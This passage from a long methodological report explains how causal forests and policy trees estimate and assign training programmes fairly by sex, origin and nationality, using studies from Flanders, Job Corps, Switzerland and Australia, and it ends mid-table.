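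### What a report without origin would have hidden

Suppose the employment service can pay for 100 more places in short vocational training. An official who knows only the average effect expects 340 extra months of work, whoever gets the places. The results by country of birth suggest 580 extra months if the places go to migrants and 210 if they go to people born in Belgium.

Courses went slightly more often to people with better Dutch. On a scale of Dutch proficiency from 0 to 3, non-participants averaged 2.4, people in short vocational training 2.5 and people in long vocational training 2.7. Cockx and colleagues also compared each programme's effect on its own participants with its effect on other groups, and found no sign that caseworkers were matching people to the programmes that would help them most. An official would need both facts in the report to notice that courses were going to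 people with better Dutch while people with worse Dutch gained more.

Removing origin and language from the data could also have biased the average effects. The modified causal forest uses the same variables to remove confounding and to find differences in effect, and these two were among those that contributed most to its estimates. Removing only country of birth would have left language as a partial proxy for it. The official would then have seen that people with poor Dutch gained more, but not how migrants from Eastern Europe compared with those from Turkey or Morocco, who have lower employment rates than other foreigners.

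The study then simulated rules for assigning people to programmes. In the 2020 text, moving participants to the programmes with the highest estimated effect for them, with the number of places fixed, raised time in work by nearly 20% and cut time in unemployment by 8%. In their 2023 article, Cockx and colleagues put both changes at more than one month in 30. A policy tree with three levels of questions achieved a similar gain in employment but only half the reduction in unemployment. Most of its employment gains came from sending people over 28 from Eastern European Union countries to vocational training, and people with poor Dutch from other foreign countries to orientation training.

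The second change looks odd, because short vocational training seems to help people with poor Dutch far more than orientation training does. A likely reason is that the number of places is fixed, so somebody has to fill the orientation courses, and people with poor Dutch lose least by attending them. An official who saw the estimates for each group could instead close some orientation courses and pay for more short vocational ones. Rehill and Biddle note that a model cannot add new options of this kind. A rule that uses country of birth would also have to satisfy the fairness rules for models with direct power.

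None of this explains why people born abroad gained more. "Short vocational training" covers many different courses, and the records list 31 sectors across all vocational training. People born abroad would gain more on average if they more often trained for occupations short of workers, even if each course worked equally well for everyone.

### One programme, different courses

Heiler and Knaus (2021), in *Effect or Treatment Heterogeneity?*, provide a way to separate these explanations when the data record which version of a programme each person received. Let τ_t(x) be the effect of version t on people with characteristics x, compared with no programme. Let q_t(x) be the share of participants with those characteristics who get version t, and q_t the share among all participants. An ordinary evaluation that treats the programme as a single treatment estimates

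nATE(x) = Σ q_t(x) · τ_t(x)

which is the "natural" average effect, given the versions these people actually get. The second quantity uses the overall shares for everyone:

rATE(x) = Σ q_t · τ_t(x)

This is the "random" average effect, the one that would result if a lottery gave everyone the same chance of each version. The difference between the two is

Δ(x) = nATE(x) − rATE(x) = Σ [q_t(x) − q_t] · τ_t(x)

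If rATE differs between two groups, they must respond differently to at least one version. A positive Δ means that a group does better with its actual mix of versions than it would under the lottery, and a negative Δ means that it does worse.

Heiler and Knaus (2025), in *Heterogeneity Analysis with Heterogeneous Treatments*, give an example that fits in a small table. Course A is worth one month of work to anyone who takes it and course B two months. Two-thirds of women take course A, but only one-third of men. (The units and the equal numbers of women and men are added here for illustration.)

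| | Share in course A | Share in course B | nATE | rATE | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.50 | −0.17 |
| Men | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.50 | +0.17 |

The ordinary evaluation finds that women gain a third of a month less than men, although both courses work at least as well for women. An official who gave men priority because of this result would penalise women for having received the worse course.

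The mix of courses can also hide a real difference. If women gained a third of a month more than men from each course, their average would rise to 1.67 months and the evaluation would show no gap. In an example from the earlier paper, a programme has two versions, one that helps everyone and one that harms everyone. Three-quarters of one group get the helpful version and three-quarters of the other get the harmful one, so the programme appears to help the first group and hurt the second.

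The 2025 paper replaces this two-part split with a finer one. For a gap between women (w) and men (m), the first two parts are

Δ₁ = Σ q_t · [τ_t(w) − τ_t(m)]

Δ₂ = Σ [q_t(w) − q_t(m)] · τ_t

where τ_t is the average effect of version t on everyone. Δ₁ measures different responses to the same version. Δ₂ measures whether one group gets more of the versions that work better on average. In the table, Δ₂ is −1/3 and accounts for the whole gap. Two further parts measure whether each group gets the versions that suit it particularly well, and whether individuals within the group do.

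The average effect of training can differ between women and men even when they take each course at the same rates, because it also depends on which individuals take which course. Suppose course A has no effect, while course B adds half a month of work for people with children and takes away half a month for everyone else. Half of all women and half of all men have children. Men take course B with a probability of one-half whether or not they have children, so their average effect is zero. Women take it with a probability of one-third if they have children and two-thirds if they don't. Half of all women still take course B, but most of them have no children, so women's average effect is −0.08 months.

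### The gap in Job Corps

Job Corps has trained disadvantaged Americans aged 16 to 24 since 1964. It enrols about 50,000 people a year and combines schooling, vocational training and help finding a job. In an experiment between 1994 and 1996, a lottery decided which applicants got access. Several studies of the experiment found that women gained less than men. But participants plan their training with counsellors, and men more often train for well-paid craft jobs, while women more often train for service jobs.

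Heiler and Knaus analysed 9,708 people from the experiment and measured weekly earnings four years after the lottery. They distinguished 11 versions of the offer, including training for clerical, health, welding and construction work, participation without vocational training, and not taking up the place. The table shows the effects in dollars a week, with p-values in brackets.

| | With the actual mix (nATE) | With the same mix for all (rATE) | Due to the mix (Δ) |
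|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9.4 (0.081) | 16.0 (0.007) | −6.7 (0.053) |
| Men | 17.8 (0.001) | 18.3 (0.001) | −0.5 (0.790) |
| Women minus men | −8.5 (0.262) | −2.3 (0.777) | −6.2 (0.116) |

About 73% of the gap comes from the mix of training. In a simple comparison of averages, women gain $7.6 a week less than men, and the 2025 paper attributes $6.2 of that to differences in training. In the finer split, women did worse than they would have if training places had been assigned by lottery, because they more often trained for occupations with lower average returns. Heiler and Knaus found almost no difference in how women and men responded to the same training.

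The point estimates support this reading, but they are imprecise, and none of the three differences in the bottom row of the table is statistically significant. Judging by its p-value, the gap that remains under the same mix has a 95% confidence interval from about −$18 to +$14 a week. The data are compatible with women and men responding equally, and with a gap twice as large as the one the study was meant to explain. The 73% figure is a ratio of two uncertain numbers and is less certain than either.

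The lottery also decided only who got access to training, not who trained as a welder or a clerk. The decomposition therefore assumes that the 55 background characteristics in the analysis capture everything that affects both the choice of training and later earnings. The 2025 paper, which uses 57 characteristics, includes one check of this assumption. After adjustment, people who won access but never enrolled should earn the same as people who lost the lottery, because neither group received any training. The estimated difference was $3.1 a week, with a standard error of 5.9. This is consistent with the assumption, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −$8 to +$15, so the check doesn't rule out a bias as large as the gender gap.

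Different versions of a treatment do not always explain so much of the difference between groups. Heiler and Knaus applied the same method to smoking in pregnancy, using 511,940 births. Smoking reduced birth weight by 69 grams more for white mothers than for black mothers. White mothers who smoked did so more heavily than black mothers who smoked, but this accounted for only 12% of the difference.

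### What each explanation would have an official do

A gap in effects between women and men can have several causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Why women might gain less | Response |
|---|---|
| The same course does less for them | Find out why and redesign the course, or give men priority if total earnings are the only aim |
| They take courses with lower returns | Change the counselling, the entry requirements or the number of places in each occupation |
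| The women who would gain most cannot attend | Provide childcare or change the timetable |
| Employers pay them less for the same skills | Act on pay, because new courses alone will not close the gap |

The choice of response can matter as much as the official's values. Suppose Job Corps can offer access to one more person. With the actual mix of training, access is worth an estimated $17.8 a week to a man and $9.4 to a woman, so an official would offer it to a woman only if the welfare weight of women, relative to men, were above 1.9. With the same mix of training for everyone, the estimates are $18.3 and $16.0, and the threshold falls to 1.14. An official with a weight of 1.5 would therefore choose a man using the first pair of figures and a woman using the second. Using the second pair makes sense only if the programme will change the training women receive.

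In Flanders, efficiency and concern for disadvantaged groups are both reasons to give migrants priority for short vocational training. The effect is 5.8 months for migrants and 2.1 months for others, so an official would give a migrant priority if they valued a month gained by a migrant at more than 0.36 of a month gained by someone else. An official who counts everyone equally and one who favours migrants would therefore make the same choice. Both could still be wrong if the extra places are in different courses from the ones migrants took in the study.

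The decomposition describes who ended up in which training, and Heiler and Knaus warn against reading it as an account of how that happened. Counsellors may have steered women towards clerical training, women may have preferred it, or a local centre may have offered little else. If many women chose it because the jobs had convenient hours, moving them to welding could achieve less than the estimates suggest. An official would have to talk to participants and counsellors to find out why women ended up in clerical training.

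### A difference in effects is not an effect of sex or origin

Because of the lottery in Job Corps, researchers can estimate the effect of access on women, and separately on men, without confounding. But the lottery does not make the women comparable with the men. The two groups may differ in schooling, work experience or family duties, any of which may affect how much a person gains. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide to experimental methods, calls the difference between the two effects the interaction between treatment and gender. The estimate shows only that the effects differ, although the word "interaction" can suggest that gender produces the difference.

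In the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary jobseekers, women gained 0.6 months more than men overall, but one month more than men in the same age group. The overall gap is smaller because more of the men were under 40, and younger people gained more. Even the one-month gap is not the effect of being a woman, since women and men of the same age may differ in other ways.

In the Flemish study, people with better Dutch gained less from short vocational training. This does not show that teaching migrants Dutch would make the training less useful to them, because people who speak good Dutch differ from people who speak none in many other respects. Even if teaching Dutch did have this effect, that would be no reason to stop. People who speak the language may gain less from a course because they can find work without it.

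How much this matters depends on the decision. An official who wants to give places to the people who will gain most needs an accurate estimate of who they are. A descriptive difference between groups is enough for that, as long as the courses and the way people choose them stay the same. An official who wants to change the courses needs to know what causes the difference.

Comparing women and men who took the same course may give a biased result because, as EGAP warns, people choose a course after they gain access. For example, women who train as welders may differ from other women in ways that male trainees don't differ from other men. Heiler and Knaus therefore consider each kind of training a separate treatment with its own confounders, which requires detailed background data.

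### What the records have to contain

An analyst needs data on people's origin to report effects by origin, and data on which course each person took to separate the effect of a course from the choice of course. Heiler and Knaus recommend planning data collection to record what each person received as well as whether they took part.

The Flemish records omit work experience from abroad, a gap that can be hard to see in the results. At the time, such experience could count towards unemployment benefit. About 30% of the people selected for the study appear to have worked for less than 12 months in the previous two years, and about 13% not at all. Many of them were probably recent migrants with long careers elsewhere. When the policy tree separates people by months of experience in Belgium, it may partly be separating them by date of arrival. The study also excluded people with disabilities,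 because they might not be fully available for work, so it doesn't show whether the courses help them.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and country of birth are ordinary personal data. An employment service may therefore know which jobseekers were born in Morocco but have no data on the ethnicity of their children who were born in Belgium.

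The EU's AI Act of 2024 contained one such exception. Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. According to the legislative tracker BILL, the law deleted Article 10(5) and added Article 4a, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as extending the legal basis for certain kinds of bias detection.

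According to the law firm DLA Piper, providers of high-risk systems may still process such data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the aim effectively. The European Commission had proposed opening the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict necessity test and defining the scope clearly. The final text allows the processing "on an exceptional basis", as Cuatrecasas puts it in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

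Campaigners have raised concerns about privacy and bias. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that the law weakens or complicates the safeguards for special categories of data. A briefing by the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) points out that biased AI can harm people with disabilities. That harm is hard to measure without data on who has a disability, but collecting such data creates a privacy risk.

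Article 4a concerns bias in AI systems, so it could help an analyst check whether a policy tree treats an ethnic minority unfairly. It probably does not cover an evaluator who asks whether a course helps that minority less than other people, which is the use of sensitive data that matters most for Rehill and Biddle's definition. That evaluator is studying the course rather than an AI system, and would normally need a different legal basis, such as the GDPR's exception for research and statistics.

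## Unemployment programmes in Switzerland: removing sensitive attributes from the assignment rule

When a policy tree assigns jobseekers to courses, no official weighs the estimates before they take effect. Rehill and Biddle accept conventional fairness rules in this situation, and Bearth and colleagues apply one such rule to unemployment programmes in Switzerland. Their method makes assignments almost independent of sex and nationality and hardly changes average employment. But the assignment rule has to use sex and nationality to achieve this, and an official who reads it learns very little about who gains from which course.

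### Jobseekers, programmes and permitted features

The data cover people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Bearth and colleagues kept residents of the German-speaking cantons and used simulated start dates for non-participants, as in the Flemish study, which left 64,262 people. Some joined a vocational, computer or language course, an employment programme, or a scheme that combined job-search help with personality development. The outcome is the number of months in work during the 31 months after the start date. Programmes were not assigned at random, so the estimates again depend on unconfoundedness.

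The sensitive attributes are sex and nationality (Swiss or foreign), which together make four groups. Bearth and colleagues chose them because the Swiss agency that oversees the programmes promotes equal opportunity regardless of sex or nationality. They also point to Austria, which quickly ended a pilot algorithm for jobseekers after public criticism over unequal treatment by gender and nationality.

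A modified causal forest first predicted each person's months in work under every option, including no programme. It used all the background characteristics in the analysis, including sex and nationality, which helped to remove confounding. The assignment rule could use only age, earnings before unemployment and whether the person had a degree. It excluded caseworkers' ratings of employability because they are subjective.

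### How a policy tree is learned

A policy tree gives everyone in the same leaf the same programme. Its policy value is the average predicted outcome if everybody follows it:

V(π) = (1/N) · Σ Γ_i(π(A_i))

Here A_i stands for the features of person i, π(A_i) is the programme the tree assigns them, and Γ_i(d) is their predicted outcome under programme d. Suppose half of all jobseekers are under 40, and this younger half would work 19 months after a computer course and 18 after a vocational one. The older half would work 16 months after a computer course and 17 after a vocational one. Sending everyone to either course gives an average of 17.5 months. A tree that splits on age, sending the younger half to computer courses and the older half to vocational ones, gives an average of 18.

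An ordinary decision tree is built one question at a time, whereas a policy tree is chosen by comparing whole trees, so its first question may be useful only because of the questions that follow it. Bearth and colleagues allowed three levels of questions, learned the trees on one part of the data and evaluated them on another.

A causal tree splits where effects differ most, but a policy tree needs a split only where the best programme changes. Suppose a computer course gives women five extra months of employment and men one, and is the best option for both. The policy tree would not need to split on sex, so its output would omit the four-month difference even without a fairness rule.

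### Ranks instead of raw values

Bearth and colleagues aim for action fairness, which requires the assigned programme D to be statistically independent of the sensitive attributes S. Leaving S out of the tree is not enough, because age, earnings and degrees differ between the four groups. Their remedy replaces each feature with the person's rank within their own group:

p = (r − 1) / (n − 1)

where r is the person's position from the lowest value upwards and n is the size of the group. Ranks run evenly from 0 to 1 in every group, so a question about one rank splits all four groups in the same proportions.

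Take a foreign woman who earned 25,000 francs before losing her job. (The incomes and group sizes here are invented.) Her earnings are the 38th lowest among 101 foreign women, so her rank is 37/100 = 0.37. If the tree assigns people with an earnings rank above 0.33 to a computer course and the rest to a vocational course, she goes to the computer course.

An employment office would find a rule about ranks hard to explain, so the last step converts the threshold back into francs. The foreign woman with a rank of exactly 0.33 earned 20,000 francs, so that is the threshold for foreign women. If nobody had that rank, the software would interpolate between the nearest two people. With 15,000 francs at rank 0.32 and 30,000 at rank 0.35, the threshold would be 15,000 + (0.01/0.03) × 15,000 = 20,000. Swiss men earned more, so their threshold at the same rank might be 45,000 francs.

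The documentation of the modified causal forest software, mcfpy's *Fairness Extensions in Optimal Policy*, describes a variant that replaces each rank with the value at that rank in the whole population. For a continuous feature such as earnings, both versions lead to the same splits.

When a feature has few values, many people share the same one, and the software breaks these ties by giving them random ranks within the range they share. Suppose 60% of foreign women and 40% of Swiss men have no degree. The women without a degree get ranks between 0 and 0.6, and the men without one get ranks between 0 and 0.4. If the tree splits at rank 0.4, all of these men fall below the threshold, but only two-thirds of the women do. Chance determines which women those are, so two foreign women with identical records can get different courses.

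The adjustment treats one feature at a time, so it does not remove group differences in how features relate to each other. Suppose earnings rise with age in one group and fall with age in another. After ranking, both groups have the same spread of ages and of earnings. But a rule that selects people in the older half with earnings in the lower half would select nobody from the first group and half of the second. Adjusting each feature given the others would solve this in principle, but Bearth and colleagues consider the distributions this requires too hard to estimate.

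### What fairness cost in Switzerland

The table shows the results for people whose data were not used to train the forest or learn the trees. Cramér's V measures how strongly the assigned programme depends on the group, from 0 for no dependence to 1 for complete dependence. The black box gives each person the programme with the highest prediction.

| Assignment rule | Mean months in work | Cramér's V | In vocational courses | In computer courses |
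|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 | 0.065 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Black box | 18.17 | 0.097 | 36.9% | 62.9% |
| Black box with adjusted predictions | 18.15 | 0.028 | 37.5% | 62.0% |
| Everyone in a computer course | 17.87 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Tree with sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 | 20.1% | 79.9% |
| Tree without sex and nationality | 17.88 | 0.266 | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| Adjusted tree in original units | 17.88 | 0.077 | 19.2% | 80.8% |

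If there were only two groups of equal size, the V of the three trees would correspond to gaps of about 37, 17 and 6 percentage points in the share sent to vocational courses. Leaving out sex and nationality therefore removes about half of the gap, and the rank adjustment removes most of the rest. A statistical test still rejects full independence for the adjusted tree. The caseworkers' V of 0.065 is not directly comparable with the trees' values, because V is scaled by the number of options and the caseworkers chose among six instead of two. Without that scaling, their figure would be about 0.11, roughly one and a half times the adjusted tree's 0.077.

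The trees' lead of more than three months over the caseworkers is a poor guide to what an employment office could achieve. Bearth and colleagues deliberately ignored limits on budget and capacity, so every simulated rule puts everyone in a programme, whereas three-quarters of these jobseekers were not in one. The adjusted tree would need almost 60 times as many places in computer courses as there were. With so many graduates competing for the same jobs, each might gain less than the few who took these courses in 2003.

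The tree that uses sex and nationality yields only 0.036 more months of work per person than sending everyone to a computer course. The adjusted tree reduces that advantage to 0.009 months. The loss of 0.027 months is less than a day per person, but it is three-quarters of the advantage. Bearth and colleagues report no standard errors for these values, and differences this small could easily be noise. On these figures, an office might as well send everyone to a computer course, which is perfectly action fair and needs no tree.

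The black box outperforms that simple rule by about nine days, but the true advantage is probably smaller. Each person is assigned the programme with the highest predicted outcome, and that same prediction is then counted as the result, so overestimates inflate the figure.

The adjusted tree does better on later outcomes, which leave out the months when people are still on a course. In months 13 to 24, it keeps about two-thirds of the advantage that the tree with sex and nationality has over assigning everyone to a computer course, and its V is only 0.016. Simply deleting the two attributes can make assignments less equal. In the same analysis, the tree without sex and nationality has a V of 0.379, compared with 0.263 for the tree that includes them, because other features acted as proxies.

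Predicted time in work can also change a lot for a few people even when the average loss is near zero. Compared with the tree that simply leaves out sex and nationality, the adjusted tree lowers predicted time in work for 577 of the 11,860 people in the evaluation (4.9%) and raises it for 595 (5.0%).

| Predicted change | People | Women | Swiss | Average earnings before unemployment (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
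| −2.16 months | 185 | 54% | 79% | 25,671 |
| −1.00 months | 392 | 58% | 59% | 27,756 |
| None on average | 10,688 | 43% | 64% | 43,965 |
| +0.93 months | 399 | 52% | 65% | 27,246 |
| +1.97 months | 196 | 58% | 73% | 28,049 |

Most of the winners and most of the losers are women, so the adjustment does not simply move months of work from one sex to the other. The people affected are older than the rest and had much lower earnings, so the adjustment mostly reassigns courses among jobseekers who were already in a weak position.

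### Equal shares through unequal thresholds

The adjusted tree in original units first splits people by sex and nationality into four groups, each with its own thresholds for age, earnings and degrees. The thresholds differ most between Swiss men and foreign women. In the invented example, a Swiss man who earned 25,000 francs is below his group's threshold of 45,000 and goes to a vocational course, while a foreign woman with the same earnings goes to a computer course.

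He could reasonably object that he was treated differently because of his sex and nationality. He might appeal to the same equality article of the Swiss constitution that Bearth and colleagues cite to support action fairness.

Much of this dispute is about two meanings of equal treatment. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, use a conditional version of action fairness, which requires people with the same characteristics x to have the same chance of each programme whatever their group:

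π(a | s, x) = π(a | s′, x)

Any rule that ignores sex and nationality satisfies this condition. By that standard, the unadjusted tree with a V of 0.266 is fair and the adjusted tree with a V of 0.077 is unfair. When people's characteristics differ between groups, a rule based on those characteristics will usually fail one of the two tests. An agency has to choose between equal shares for groups and equal rules for individuals, and it cannot make that choice from data alone.

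### What an official learns from the adjusted tree

The tree and the table of results show an official who would go to which course, how many places each course needs and how equal the shares are, all of which matter for running the programmes. The tree and table do not show the average effect of a vocational course on foreign women, or how that compares with its effect on Swiss men.

The thresholds may mislead officials. In an unadjusted tree, a question about sex means that the best course differs between women and men with otherwise similar features. In the adjusted tree, sex and nationality appear at the top only because earnings, ages and degrees are distributed differently in the four groups. An official might take the lower threshold for foreign women as evidence that computer courses suit them better, when it reflects only a difference in past pay.

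Bearth and colleagues' preferred version adjusts the predictions as well as the features, so that the distribution of predicted months under each programme is the same in all four groups. The adjustment therefore also makes each programme's average effect the same across the groups. This does not distort the reported policy values, because Bearth and colleagues evaluate the finished tree with the original predictions. But if an analyst gave an official the adjusted predictions as findings, the official would not see the differences between groups that he or she needs to know about.

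### Equal assignments or equal outcomes

Bearth and colleagues distinguish action fairness, which concerns who gets a programme, from value fairness, which concerns the results. They take this distinction from Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2024), *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*. An office can achieve action fairness without reducing inequality in employment. Versions of value fairness differ in how much inequality they allow. For example, *Regularizing fairness in optimal policy learning with distributional targets* lets the decision-maker limit how far a subgroup's outcomes can differ from the population's.

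The earlier example of 1,000 imaginary jobseekers shows how the two standards can differ. Among those under 40, the 200 women would work seven months with training and four without, and the 300 men would work eight months with training and six without.

| Rule for people under 40 | Women trained | Men trained | Women's months | Men's months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train nobody | 0% | 0% | 4 | 6 |
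| Train everyone | 100% | 100% | 7 | 8 |
| Train all women and half of the men | 100% | 50% | 7 | 7 |

The first two rules are action fair but leave a gap in outcomes. The third closes the gap by training half of the men instead of all of them, so men lose a month each on average and women gain nothing.

The comparison changes when places are scarce. With 350 places for these 500 people, an action-fair rule trains 70% of each group. Women then average 6.1 months and men 7.4, for a total of 3,440 months. Training all the women and half of the men also takes 350 places, but it yields 3,500 months and equal outcomes. Value fairness raises the total here because women, the worse-off group, also gain more from training. The Swiss study ignores capacity, so it cannot show which of these situations an employment office is in.

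Bian and colleagues, who call value fairness "outcome fairness", work out when a rule can satisfy both standards for people with the same characteristics. Let g₁ be the gap between women's and men's expected outcomes with training, and g₀ the gap without it. If both groups have the same probability p of training, the gap in outcomes is

p · g₁ + (1 − p) · g₀

This can be zero only if g₁ and g₀ have opposite signs or at least one of them is zero. When the signs are opposite, the only solution is p = g₀ / (g₀ − g₁). Among people under 40 in the example, women are behind men with or without training (g₁ = −1 and g₀ = −2), so no rule can satisfy both standards. Among people aged 40 and over, g₁ is 0 and g₀ is −1, so training everyone satisfies both.

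A rule that satisfies only value fairness exists more often. For such a rule to exist, the range of outcomes that women can reach has to overlap with the range for men, as a range of four to seven months overlaps with one of six to eight.

A doubly fair rule can leave both groups worse off than a less equal one. Suppose women would work eight months with training and four without, while men would work seven and six. The gap between women and men is then +1 month with training and −2 without, and training two-thirds of each group gives both an average of 6.67 months. Training everybody would raise the average to eight months for women and seven for men.

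When exact double fairness is impossible, Bian and colleagues search for rules that cannot be made fairer by one standard without becoming less fair by the other, and choose the one with the best results. They applied this method to 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme for students in North America. The outcome was whether applicants later worked in start-ups. Without a limit on places, the best rule was to admit everyone, which is also action fair. The conflict appeared only after they capped admissions at 179, the number actually admitted.

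| Rule for 179 places | Estimated share later working in start-ups | Unfairness in admission | Unfairness in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results only | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Double fairness method | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Existing method, fair admission only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The unfairness measures are average squared differences between women and men with the same recorded characteristics. For a rule that gives a definite yes or no, 0.68 means that changing only the recorded sex would reverse the decision for 68% of applicants. The double fairness method removed most of that dependence but lowered start-up work by about one percentage point. The sample is small, with only about 90 women, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

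Both standards also assume that people take up the programmes they are offered. Zhou notes in *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning* that assignments are often only suggestions, and that people who might benefit most from social services often do not take them up. If women with young children turn down full-time courses more often than other jobseekers, equal offers will lead to unequal attendance and probably to unequal outcomes.

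### Constraining the estimates instead of the rule

Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, impose fairness at an earlier stage. They fit the estimated effects τ̂ as closely as possible to the data, subject to a limit on the difference in average estimated effect between two groups:

| E[τ̂ | S = 0] − E[τ̂ | S = 1] | ≤ δ

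The resulting rule treats everyone with an estimated effect above zero. Kim and Zubizarreta prove an upper bound on the welfare lost relative to the best possible rule. The bound adds the error from using a simplified formula for the effects, the error in the nuisance models, and a term for the fairness constraint. The last term is zero when δ is large enough for the constraint to have no influence. More data can shrink the error in the nuisance models but cannot remove the constraint term.

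The theorem gives only an upper bound on the welfare loss, not its size in practice. In a simulation, some unfairness could be removed with no noticeable loss, but each further reduction lowered welfare by more than the last. Setting δ to zero lowered welfare by 0.13 points. Under the formula that generated the data, the ideal rule raises welfare by about 1.05 points over treating nobody, so the constraint removed roughly an eighth of the possible gain.

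Kim and Zubizarreta also applied the method to American defendants awaiting trial, with race as the sensitive attribute and rearrest within two years as the outcome. The constraint cut the measured disparity in decisions between black and white defendants from 0.32 to 0.09, but it raised the estimated risk of rearrest from 0.27 to 0.34. They describe this increase of about a quarter as small, though a court might well think it large.

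Constraining the estimates does not guarantee fair decisions either. Two groups can have the same average estimated effect but very different shares of people whose estimated effect is above zero. Kim and Zubizarreta acknowledge this and say that a fair rule requires a different method.

Constrained estimates would mislead an official who used them as advice, just as the equalised estimates for the two training plans would. In the simulation, the true average effect is +2 points in one group and −2 in the other, but when δ is zero, the estimated average is the same for both.

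### When a constraint belongs in the rule

Equal shares make most sense when a rule allocates a benefit that people in every group want and no one reviews individual cases. Bearth and colleagues consider action fairness most relevant when the effect has the same sign in all groups, even if its size varies. Equal shares can be absurd for programmes designed for one group. If an office sent equal shares of native speakers and foreigners to courses in the local language, the native speakers would waste their time and probably stay unemployed longer.

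*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) proposes a standard that avoids this problem. Its "benefit fairness" requires people with the same expected benefit to have the same chance of treatment, whichever group they belong to. Native speakers gain nothing from the language course, so the office need not send them. In the example with 350 places, young women would go first because they would gain three months and young men only two.

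Plecko and Bareinboim prove that the best rule within a budget can always satisfy this standard, so meeting it does not worsen total outcomes. However, the standard permits large differences between groups. In their example of cancer surgery, the benefit rises with the severity of the illness and men are more severely ill, so the best rule assigns surgery to 75% of the men and 25% of the women. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the benefits differ, and they add a stricter standard for cases where the decision-maker regards part of the cause as discrimination.

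Choosing among these standards is a policy decision, and the people who make it need the unconstrained estimates. A minister considering equal rates of training should know that, in the example with 350 places, they would mean 60 fewer months of work and leave women 1.3 months behind men. A report on the adjusted rule alone would show only that 70% of each group gets a place. An employment service can use a constrained tree for daily assignments and still publish the unadjusted effects by sex and nationality, so that officials can decide whether to change the constraint, add places or redesign a course.

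## Returns to schooling in Australia: what an opaque model shows and hides

Publishing a policy's effects by sex or nationality helps officials only if an analyst can get those effects out of the model in a readable form. In their paper on transparency, Rehill and Biddle trained a causal forest of 50,000 trees on Australian data about education and income, then tried the main tools for explaining its estimates. Every tool left out something an official would need, and differences by sex or ethnic origin were among the easiest to lose.

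### One survey, two analyses

The data come from the 2021–22 wave of HILDA, the Household, Income and Labour Dynamics in Australia survey. The March 2024 preprint estimates how much an extra year of education adds to income, with a higher school-leaving age as the hypothetical policy. For the published article, Rehill and Biddle redid the analysis, comparing people who have a bachelor's degree with people who only finished high school.

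| | Preprint | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | One more year of education | A bachelor's degree instead of high school only |
| People | 15,360 | 7,874 |
| Background variables | 34 | 33 |
| Average gain in income (standard error) | $5,753 ($316) | $20,455 ($2,001) |

The two averages are compatible. A bachelor's degree usually takes three years in Australia, and three times $5,753 is about $17,300, which lies within the 95% confidence interval for a degree ($16,500 to $24,400).

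Because the treatment is measured in years of education rather than as a yes or no, the forest in the preprint predicts how many years each person would complete instead of their chance of treatment. The effect is again the slope of the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals.

A minister considering a higher leaving age would need the average effect on the teenagers the law would keep in school. Neither average quite measures that, and the $5,753 figure covers everyone, including people whose extra year was at university. Rehill and Biddle present the study as a demonstration of methods and consider an established natural experiment a more convincing way to estimate the effect. They also expect that important confounders are missing, because the usable variables mostly describe family background.

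### Why only 34 of 6,993 variables were usable

Most of the 6,993 possible controls in HILDA would bias the estimate if they were included in the nuisance models, though a newcomer to causal analysis might include them all. The survey measures people's circumstances years after they finished their education, so education may have changed nearly everything the survey records, including occupation, health, marriage and place of residence. Economists use the term "bad control" for a variable that biases an estimate when the analyst adjusts for it. On this point Rehill and Biddle cite a 2021 paper by Hünermund, Kaminski and Schmitt on causal machine learning in business.

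One kind of bad control is a mediator, a variable through which the treatment works. Suppose professional jobs pay $90,000 and all other jobs pay $60,000, whatever a person's education. An extra year of education raises the chance of a professional job from 30% to 50%, so it raises pay by 0.2 × $30,000 = $6,000 on average. An analyst who adjusts for occupation compares professionals with professionals and other workers with other workers. Within each group, people with the extra year earn the same as people without it, so the estimated effect is zero.

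The other kind is a collider, a variable affected by both the treatment and another cause of the outcome. Suppose half of all people have an extra year of education and half are ambitious, with no connection between the two. Everyone earns $50,000, plus $6,000 for the extra year and $10,000 for ambition. People become managers if they have either the extra year or ambition, but the job itself doesn't raise their pay. Managers with the extra year earn $61,000 on average, because half of them are ambitious, while managers without it earn $60,000, because all of them are ambitious. Adjusting for being a manager therefore shrinks the apparent effect of the extra year from $6,000 to $1,000.

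Nuisance models are prone to this error because a person's current job predicts income very well, and the software cannot determine from the data that the job came after the education. The analyst has to remove such variables by hand. Some of the 34 remaining variables are also debatable, because education may affect them. People who study longer may leave home at a different age, or finish school in a different country, than if they had stopped earlier.

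Rehill and Biddle suggest that one later variable, the number of children a woman has, could go into the trees that look for differences in effect, though not into the nuisance models. This might show that mothers gain less from education. The grf software allows separate lists of variables, but EconML, the package they needed for one of the explanation tools, does not, so they left the number of children out. Including it would need care in any case. If education changes who has children, mothers with more education are no longer comparable to mothers with less, for the same reason that the managers in the example are not comparable.

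### What the shuffling tests can detect

A refutation test removes any real effect from the data and checks that the estimated effect disappears. Rehill and Biddle ran two such tests. In the first, they shuffled education among the respondents, so that each person kept their own income and background but received somebody else's education. In the second, they shuffled income instead.

| What they shuffled | Preprint: estimate (standard error) | Published article: estimate (standard error) |
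|---|---|---|
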